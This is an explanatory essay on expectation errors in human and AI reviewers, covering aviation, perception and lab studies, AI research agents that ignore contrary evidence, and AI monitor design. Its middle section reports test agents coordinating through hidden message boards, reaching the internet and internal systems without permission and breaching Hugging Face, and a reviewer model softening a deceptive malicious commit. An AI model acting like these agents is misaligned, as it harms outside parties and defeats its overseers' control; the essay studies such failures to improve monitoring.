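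In an easier task, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one, and it changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, so it was not simply copying. When an invented second model contradicted it, its confidence also fell by 2 to 2.5 times as much as the second model's stated accuracy justified. The Kegworth pilots faced no such contradiction, because nobody told them they had shut down the wrong engine.

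The causes are partly conjecture for both the crew and the models. The flight recorder confirms that the shuddering stopped as the right throttle closed, and the commander said that the clearing smoke convinced him. Trimble's suggestion that stress made the pilots less likely to question their decision rests on general research, because nobody formally assessed how these two pilots respond to pressure. Stress and radio calls can't explain the models' bias. Khullar and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave like coherent agents also make them stand by their earlier actions, but they didn't test this. They also tested only short exchanges, so it is unknown whether the bias grows when a model has built many later steps on its first mistake, as the crew did.

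## Scientists who explained away unexpected results

The Kegworth pilots had only minutes to notice that the evidence contradicted their decision. Scientists usually have weeks and can repeat an experiment, yet they too sometimes explain away results that don't fit what they believe.

*On the Perception of Incongruity* (Bruner and Postman, 1949) describes the classic experiment on how people react to things that don't fit their expectations. In it, 28 students looked at playing cards, including trick cards in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer each time until the student had named it correctly twice in a row. On average, students needed 28 milliseconds for normal cards and 114 for trick cards. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about one in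 ten trick cards even when shown them for a full second.

Of the 28 students, 27 at some point reported an ordinary card instead. They called a red six of spades the six of spades if they went by shape, or the six of hearts if they went by colour. Half the students saw red spades and clubs in a colour between the real and the expected one, such as purple or brown. Sixteen became confused at times, and one said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

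Some students kept their first guess through dozens of exposures, and one called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Students who had already seen two or three trick cards recognised the next one in 84 milliseconds, while those whose first card was a trick card took 360. Earlier practice with normal cards didn't help, so the change in expectation probably mattered more than practice, although the design could not fully separate the two.

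Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing the unexpected. A simpler explanation is that people recognise familiar things faster. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Horner and Tung re-examined the experiment in 2011, got mixed results, and judged them inconsistent with resistance. Guessing "six of hearts" after a glimpse of a red six is also sensible, because ordinary packs contain no red spades, but it is less sensible for a student to give the same wrong answer after dozens of looks.

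### Seven responses to contrary data

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, listed seven ways in which people respond to data that contradict their theory. Suppose a doctor in the 1980s believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, and reads that antibiotics cured most of the patients in a trial. The doctor could:

- **ignore the data**, and never mention the trial again
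- **reject the data**, for example by saying that the trial was badly run
- **exclude the data**, by saying that these patients had an infection, which a theory of ordinary ulcers need not explain
- **hold the data in abeyance**, by admitting that the theory can't explain the cures yet but trusting that it will
- **reinterpret the data**, by saying that the treatment reassured the patients and so reduced their stress
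- **change the theory slightly**, by saying that stress causes ulcers by helping bacteria to grow
- **change the theory**, and conclude that bacteria cause ulcers

Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found general support for the list but added an eighth response, which is to remain unsure whether the data are valid. Research Outreach describes a later synthesis by Potvin with 11 responses, including not noticing the contradiction. That response can be a perceptual error. Most of the others concern what a person concludes from a result they have taken in.

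The list does not show which response is right in a given case. For instance, rejecting the ulcer trial would be reasonable if it had no comparison group.

### What scientists blame first

To find out how working scientists respond to unexpected results, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of these meetings and found that 223 of the 417 results discussed contradicted the scientists' predictions.

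The scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 unexpected results and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results with further experiments, and 84 occurred again. For those 84, they offered 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that his team saw scientists propose a theory when a pattern emerged, but never suddenly because of a single unexpected finding.

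Seventy of the results that the scientists followed up did not recur, which suggests that the scientists were often right to blame the method. They did not follow up another 69, and some of those may have been real effects.

The same researchers tried to reproduce this behaviour with 32 volunteers, who judged whether a red pill made people happy. The volunteers first read a description that made such an effect plausible, implausible or neither, and then saw the outcomes of 40 patients one by one. When the effect was plausible, their ratings were 2.0 points higher on a five-point scale for strong evidence than for weak evidence, but when it was implausible, the difference was only 1.3 points. After all 40 patients, the plausible and implausible conditions no longer differed significantly in this respect. This fits the pattern in the laboratories, where repetition made scientists take unexpected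 results more seriously, though with so few volunteers it doesn't prove that the gap between the conditions had disappeared.

### A gorilla in the data

A theory can also affect whether scientists come across an unexpected result at all. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average daily steps, and then say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

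The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher describe these students as almost five times more likely to find it, but the odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood. For example, if 30 percent of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, the same odds ratio would put the figure for the others at 67 percent. The result comes from only 33 students, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 30 experiments.

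Students with hypotheses often never drew the plot, because they could answer their three questions without it. Their miss was therefore a search error, unlike that of the radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla in a lung scan and didn't notice it.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that nobody explores data without some expectation, since even choosing what to plot involves an idea of what might matter. They add that the gorilla is as irrelevant to the health data as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that they only recommend exploring rich data with an open mind instead of, or in addition to, testing a specific hypothesis. But the gorilla is more relevant than the cloud, because real step counts do not form a gorilla, so an analyst who saw the picture would know that someone had made up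 the data.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large drop in springtime ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone there since 1978, but according to a popular story, its software had discarded the low readings as errors.

Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data at NASA, have given a different account. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because such low values seemed implausible, but it did not delete them. In 1984, the team noticed many flagged readings over Antarctica from October 1983. A ground station at the South Pole had reported much higher values, so the satellite seemed to be at fault. The station's values later turned out to be wrong. By the time the British paper appeared, the NASA team was already preparing to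 present the low readings at a conference.

By this account, the software kept the evidence of the ozone hole but flagged it as doubtful because it contradicted the expectation built into the program. A faulty check then made the doubt seem justified, but the team kept investigating.

### When discounting a result is reasonable

Scientists are often right to suspect a mistake first. The University of Luxembourg's *Scientific sleuthing for reproducible results* describes how researchers found traces of non-human genetic material in human blood. Most of it turned out to come from contaminated laboratory materials. In interviews, the molecular biologists Dunbar observed also said they were cautious because such mistakes are common.

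A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a laboratory is 95 percent sure of a theory, so the odds are 19 to 1 in its favour. An experiment gives an unexpected result 90 percent of the time if the theory is wrong, and 10 percent of the time if it is right, because of mistakes in the procedure. An unexpected result is therefore nine times as likely if the theory is wrong:

odds after one unexpected result = 19 / 9 ≈ 2.1

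odds after two unexpected results = 19 / (9 × 9) ≈ 0.23

After one such result, the odds are still about 2 to 1 in favour of the theory, so a mistake is the more likely explanation. After two such results, the odds are about 4 to 1 against the theory. Scientists who blame the method at first and reconsider the theory when the result recurs may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly both times.

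The second result counts this much only if the same mistake could not have caused both. If both experiments used the same contaminated chemical, the repeat adds almost no evidence. A good follow-up therefore changes the suspect part of the method.

Soundly discounting an unexpected result differs from dismissing it mainly in what the scientist does next. A scientist who soundly discounts a result can name a mistake that would have produced it, looks for that mistake, and is less confident in the theory until the matter is settled. In the example, confidence should fall from 95 to 68 percent, even though the theory is still more likely true than false. A scientist who dismisses the result stays at 95 percent and treats the next contrary result as if it were the first.

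In the laboratories Dunbar studied, scientists usually went straight to the next experiment when a result matched their prediction. This saves time, but it makes them less likely to find a mistake that happens to support their theory than one that contradicts it.

### AI agents that don't use their results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs testing how AI agents handle evidence across eight scientific domains. The agents' tasks included simulating materials, identifying unknown ions by adding chemicals to a solution, and working out the layout of a hidden circuit. The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

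To examine the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the runs, for example as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. In 68 percent of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26 percent of the runs, and in 71 percent it never revised a belief.

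These figures are shares of runs, not of individual results, so the agents did not necessarily ignore 68 percent of their evidence. An agent also has nothing to revise if all its results agree with its first idea. Evidence went unused most often in routine tasks such as running a simulation (82 percent of runs), where the agents often did well. The figure was 60 percent in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether scientists would have done better. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

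In another experiment, the researchers gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with some routine tasks, but on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, agents improved only when given nearly the whole run. If the agents had failed mainly because they held on to a bad first guess, as some of Bruner and Postman's students did, a good start should have helped more.

### Planted false results

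In June 2026, *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether AI agents would question a false result. The agents, which included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out research projects based on 30 neuroscience papers, in which they chose a question, proposed a study and received its result. Some results were plausible but invented, and contradicted the paper. An agent passed the test if it immediately asked to repeat the study.

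When Cui showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether they were scientifically valid, many were right only about half the time. Agents working on a research project sometimes questioned an even smaller share of the false results. Cui attributes this to "cognitive tunneling", in which an agent neglects checking because it is concentrating on making progress and keeping its story coherent.

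The results also support the explanation that agents may have had a stricter criterion for requesting a repeat, rather than lower sensitivity to false results. They asked for repeats far less often after true results than after false ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Rarely asking for repeats would lower the share of false results they caught even if they were no worse at recognising them.

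The availability check is also weak here. A model that does little better than guessing when asked directly may miss a false result because it doesn't know enough neuroscience. Even an expert may have no reason to repeat the study if the invented result is plausible.

### Answers that outlast their evidence

Zhang and Li used a cleaner design in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026). They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, each with a dataset that contained the answer. They then altered the data, removing the evidence for the correct answer in one version and changing it to support a different option in another. The same agents analysed every version in separate sessions.

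In one case, the researchers asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, but they had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. An agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Across the Claude agents, 35 percent of runs with missing evidence stated that the data could not settle the question, but 84 percent of the runs that stated this still gave the original answer.

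The format partly explains this, because the agents had to choose an option and could rule out the others. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often. Reversing the evidence is a better test because the data then support a definite answer.

| Model | Score with original data | Score with no data | Followed reversed data |
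|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% |

The models could answer most of the questions without any data. Sonnet 5 knew the most answers in advance and followed the reversed data least often, while Haiku 4.5 knew the fewest and followed the reversed data most often. With five models and 18 questions, this pattern is only suggestive.

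The researchers therefore tested the role of prior knowledge directly by replacing every gene name with a meaningless code in the ten questions about specific genes. The Claude agents' score without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to guessing, but their score with the original data barely changed. The agents now followed the reversed evidence in 93 percent of runs, up from 58 percent.

This nearly meets all three conditions for an expectation error, although the gene names may also have affected the analysis in other ways.

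The agents could still have had good reason to keep the original answer, because when a dataset contradicts decades of biology, a mix-up in the data is more likely than a discovery. But most of those runs never mentioned a conflict, and a scientist who suspected the data should say so. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often, at 67 percent compared with 61 percent overall.

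Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon an answer that is still right. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026), Park, Lim and Choi asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After a model chose B, who had priority, the researchers withdrew that priority. In half of the cases, B also had the highest score and was still the right choice, but the models chose B again only 46.7 percent of the time. When the right choice changed, they were correct 93.1 percent of the time. Having the models write a short explanation before answering raised the 46.7 percent to 74.5 percent.

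So the models do not always resist changing their conclusions. In Park and colleagues' task, a user told the models that a reason no longer held, and they seem to have treated this as evidence that their answer was wrong. Zhang and Li's agents had to discover the change themselves, and it conflicted with their prior knowledge.

### Models that can do the calculation

Poor arithmetic probably isn't the main reason agents fail to update their beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal's *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested this in October 2026 with invented proteins. A model had to decide which of eight classes a protein belonged to after up to six experiments. It received the initial probability of each class and all the information needed to calculate how likely each result was.

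The models' probabilities soon differed widely from the correct ones when their reasoning mode was off. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models came close to the exact answer, no matter how many experiments they had seen. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well when it could run code. When models couldn't run code, they sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run.

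This doesn't contradict the findings about research agents, because the task removed two of the main difficulties. The proteins were invented, so, as with Zhang and Li's coded gene names, the models had no prior knowledge to compete with the data. The instructions also required the models to use every result and specified how much each should count. A scientist who gets an unexpected result has to notice that it matters, then estimate how likely it is that the method was at fault. A model could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion by assuming that a contrary result was almost certainly a mistake.

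### From research agents to monitors

An AI monitor that reviews research can have the same kind of expectation as the agent that did it. Zhang and Li had two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the agents' work. They gave the judges the benchmark's original answer but did not tell them that the data had been reversed. When one run followed the reversed data and another ignored them, the judges scored the run that followed the data higher only 10 to 12 percent of the time (counting ties as half).

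The judges' answer key no longer matched the data, so their mistake resembles deferring to a wrong expert. When the researchers asked them to grade whether the answer followed from the evidence, the figure rose above 70 percent. So the judges could often recognise the better work, but their original instructions led them to reward agreement with the key.

Two agents could run the same analysis, write the same explanation and give the same correct answer, although only one of them would have changed its answer if the data had been different. Even a judge without an answer key could not tell from the transcripts which one it was. A monitor would have to rerun the agents on altered data. This is easier to do with agents than with human scientists, because an agent can start again with no memory of the first attempt.

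A monitor can more easily look for results that an agent obtained but never used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something similar when it labelled the runs for Ríos-García and colleagues, and its labels matched human experts' labels 95.7 percent of the time in a check on 25 runs. It was also one of the three models whose agents left evidence unused. A model may therefore be able to spot this failure in a transcript even if it makes the same mistake in its own research, especially if its instructions describe what to look for.

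For this reason, the agents' failure rates are poor estimates of how often monitors will fail. A monitor in a new session has no hypothesis of its own to defend and no project to finish. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that pairs each agent that produces work with a critic that starts in a new session and, where possible, runs on a different model. But the critic may have learned the same biology in training and so expect the same answer.

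The scientists' reason for discounting a single anomaly also applies less well to monitors of agents' actions. A real effect in a laboratory will usually occur again when someone repeats the experiment, so scientists lose little by waiting for a second result. But an agent can do harm by copying a customer database once, and a monitor that waits for a pattern would respond too late.

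## Warnings OpenAI did not act on before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded private code and data. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

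Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a warning is a perceptual error. People who see a warning but don't act on it may have misread it because of an expectation error, or they may have understood it but, for instance, lacked the authority to act.

### Six weeks of signals

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the earliest sign that staff noticed to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team this was, what it made of the messages or whom it told. The published record does not show whether the team misread the warning or understood it and did nothing.

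On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines on a network for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board and a shared service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' activity was detected that day, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. They seem to have misjudged how much it mattered, so this was most likely a case of "seen but misread". But OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, and the staff may have been worried but felt unable to stop the run. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and better tools for doing it, which suggests both were lacking.

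On 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on a conference talk by OpenAI researchers, the company believed it had fixed the problem.

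OpenAI had dealt with the break-in but not the agents' habit of working together. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier.

The loss of the first message board is hard to fit with that account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, calls the loss a "side effect" of rebuilding the service. Axios describes OpenAI as having cleared the board, which could mean that somebody involved in the repair knew about it.

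The agents set up a new board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company already had AI monitors that read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it was not running them on these tests. This failure is the closest in the episode to a search error, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning and no monitor was reading it.

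Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, a security alert about unusual use of internal accounts led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and the next day they found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were the intruders.

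OpenAI may have had another early warning. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board for about two months, and that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and infer that staff had found out. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki.

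Nearly everything public about how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company excluded that question. In the blog post, OpenAI says that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" in early July. A nonprofit's lawsuit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control. California has also sued, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information. If internal messages come out in court, they could settle whether staff misread the warnings.

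### Odd behaviour in a hacking test

Staff who run hacking tests expect to see hacking, so a responder could reasonably dismiss the 27 June alert if they considered it alone. In an invented example where a port sweep occurs in 60 percent of tests that are going as planned and in 90 percent of those that have gone wrong, an alert about one has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which makes it weak evidence that a test has gone wrong.

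ExploitGym asks an agent to attack a particular piece of software. That task doesn't call for contact with other agents, so a test that was going as planned would not have contained a message board. The expectation of odd behaviour explains the reaction to the port sweep, but it should not have excused the message board that the responders found when they looked into the sweep.

OpenAI has not said that the responders reasoned this way, but the events of 19 July fit the idea. That alert concerned OpenAI's own internal accounts, which agents have no reason to use in a hacking test, and this time staff stopped the runs. But by then the agents had also reached far more sensitive systems, and the news from Hugging Face may have made people more watchful.

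An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show responders the same evidence and tell half of them that it came from a hacking test and half that it came from routine office work. Responders who weigh the evidence well should worry less about a port sweep if they are told it came from a hacking test, but should worry equally about a message board in both cases. If the words "hacking test" also made them worry less about the message board, that would be an expectation error. The same experiment would work on an AI monitor, which would have to be told to expect hacking when overseeing such a test.

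*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organisation can come to expect trouble and stop worrying about it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found gas damage to a ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design allowed for none. But that shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, calculated how much the rings could withstand and accepted it as a known risk. They repeated this process when later flights brought more damage.

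Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. When a departure from what people originally expected does no harm, they come to treat it as normal and judge the next, larger departure against the new standard. In Vaughan's account, each step looked reasonable to the engineers and managers who took it, and they were not knowingly risking lives.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. By 27 June, agents had been leaving each other messages for more than six weeks without any obvious damage. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Staff who knew this in June could have taken the board for a familiar quirk. But the researchers spoke to METR after the attack, so their remarks don't show what anyone knew at the time.

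The comparison is weaker in other respects. The shuttle engineers examined the same fault repeatedly over several years and formally accepted it. OpenAI's warnings came within weeks and seem to have reached different groups of people, and there is no public evidence of a review that declared message boards acceptable. The leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July had not heard of the message board, so they can't have grown used to it. Their decision better fits another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

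### A monitor tested after the event

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI says in its technical report that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team by 10 July, more than a day before the breach.

The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. During the attack, one reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." The test is a kind of availability check, and it suggests that a monitor can recognise the danger in this material. It is harder to judge how well the monitor would do on the next incident.

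OpenAI's blog post says that the developers, when reviewing past runs, used the investigation's findings to make a monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour in this incident. It is unclear whether the monitor in the paging claim had the same improvements. If it did, its success was partly guaranteed, because its developers already knew what to look for. Suppose a monitor catches half of all serious incidents, and its developers adjust it after each miss until it catches that one too. It would then catch every incident it originally missed, but it might still miss nearly half of new incidents that don't resemble the old ones.

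OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged the security team about every hacking test would have passed this retrospective test too. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs, so even a small false-alarm rate could have produced enough pages for the team to miss the important one, as in screening for rare faults.

Later models may also be harder to monitor. According to Nolan, OpenAI found in its evaluations that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A monitor that did well on the July transcripts could do worse on Astra's even if Astra behaved in the same way.

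In a fairer test, the developers would fix the monitor's instructions and cut-off in advance, then run it on later tests, including ordinary hacking tests in which nothing went wrong. They would count its false alarms as well as its catches, and include incidents that were not used to design it.

Even a perfect result would show only that the alert would have gone out. On 27 June, people at OpenAI investigated an alert, found the message board and let the run continue.

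### An OpenAI model as investigator

METR's own investigation shows how an AI reviewer can have the evidence and still downplay it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This was too much for them to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages.

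METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, arguing that other agents on the message board had approved the change and that the agent submitting it might have believed the repository's owner had too.

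This resembles a decision error because both analysis agents had the relevant facts but accepted an innocent interpretation. A transcript includes the monitored agent's justification for each step, which may influence a reviewer the way a reassuring referral letter does. METR did not test this explanation.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, though it made up only about 5 percent of the agents. METR could not rule out that the model was covering for other agents, but noticed no specific case of it lying. The model also made more ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. Better instructions helped somewhat. The researchers could not have covered so much material in six days without AI.

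The problem affects METR's explanation of why the agents acted as they did more than its count of agents on the message board, which researchers can check against the records. The explanation depends more on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected and how it summarised them, so the explanation may make the agents look better than they were.

### What happens after the alert

An alert prevents harm only if the person or model that receives it takes it seriously:

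chance of stopping an attack = chance of an alert × chance that the recipient stops the run after an alert

Suppose a monitor raises an alert in 95 percent of attacks, but the recipients expect strange behaviour and stop the run after only 30 percent of those alerts. They will stop 28.5 percent of attacks. A monitor that detected 99 percent would raise this only to 29.7 percent. Getting recipients to act on 60 percent of the original monitor's alerts would double it to 57 percent.

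Having another AI model review the alerts does not remove the problem. A model whose instructions describe the run as a hacking test may expect an alert to be harmless, just as a person might. It may also accept the agent's explanation, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule helps responders who are in doubt, but it would help much less with those who feel sure that the behaviour is a normal part of the test, because they could declare a false positive well within that time.

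## Which safeguards from medicine and aviation help AI monitors

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies after an alert has gone out. Hospitals, airports and crime laboratories also have procedures that help a reviewer reach the right verdict in the first place. Several of these procedures have close equivalents for AI reviewers, but researchers have tested only some of those equivalents.

### Two readers for each mammogram

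In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the strict version, neither knows the other's verdict, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. Most studies have found that the second reader increases the number of cancers detected, often by around a tenth.

The benefit depends on whether the two readers miss the same cases. Suppose each misses a share *m* of the faulty cases, and a case counts as caught if either of them flags it. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one reader's miss says nothing about the other's and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Then:

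share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If *m* is 20 percent, both readers miss the same 4 percent of faulty cases when *r* is 0, but 12 percent when *r* is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the second reader's benefit, from 16 percentage points to 8.

Human readers may be close to that middle case. Wolfe cites estimates that screening misses 20 to 30 percent of breast cancers. If one reader finds 80 percent and a second raises that by a tenth, the pair finds 88 percent and misses 12. This estimate is rough because the third reader sometimes overrules a correct flag. Some correlation between readers' misses is unavoidable, since a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see.

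A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy cases, independently of the other, the pair flags nearly 10 percent. Settling disagreements removes some of these false alarms.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for reviewers with different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂:

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

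An independent reviewer is not always the better choice, because it may miss more faults. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. Adding a second that misses 40 percent, with misses uncorrelated with the first's, leaves 8 percent undetected. Adding one that misses 20 percent, with misses that have a correlation of 0.25 with the first's, also leaves 8 percent.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

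AI models often have similar training data, so their mistakes may overlap more than those of two people. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance. This adjustment is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

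Researchers had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

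Using models from different companies does not reliably solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

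Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of judges contains. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine AI judges from seven model families assessed whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

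Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on such tasks. The comparison favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids that problem by using forecasts of real events. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from different questions, though, and both studies used models that are now old.

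Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few problems, but the result suggests that nearly all models fail on certain problems for a shared reason.

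### Choosing a second AI reviewer

Song's experiment compared pairs of reviews of material with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors with one review each, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent. In the mixed pair, 43 percent of the errors were missed by both models, compared with the 36 percent expected if their misses had been independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

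The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in the run used for this comparison, while Opus found 56, 37 and 29 in its three runs. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Song also scored the reviews with a program that looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors. Twenty of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Opus found. A third model, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus did when Opus reviewed its own work in the original session.

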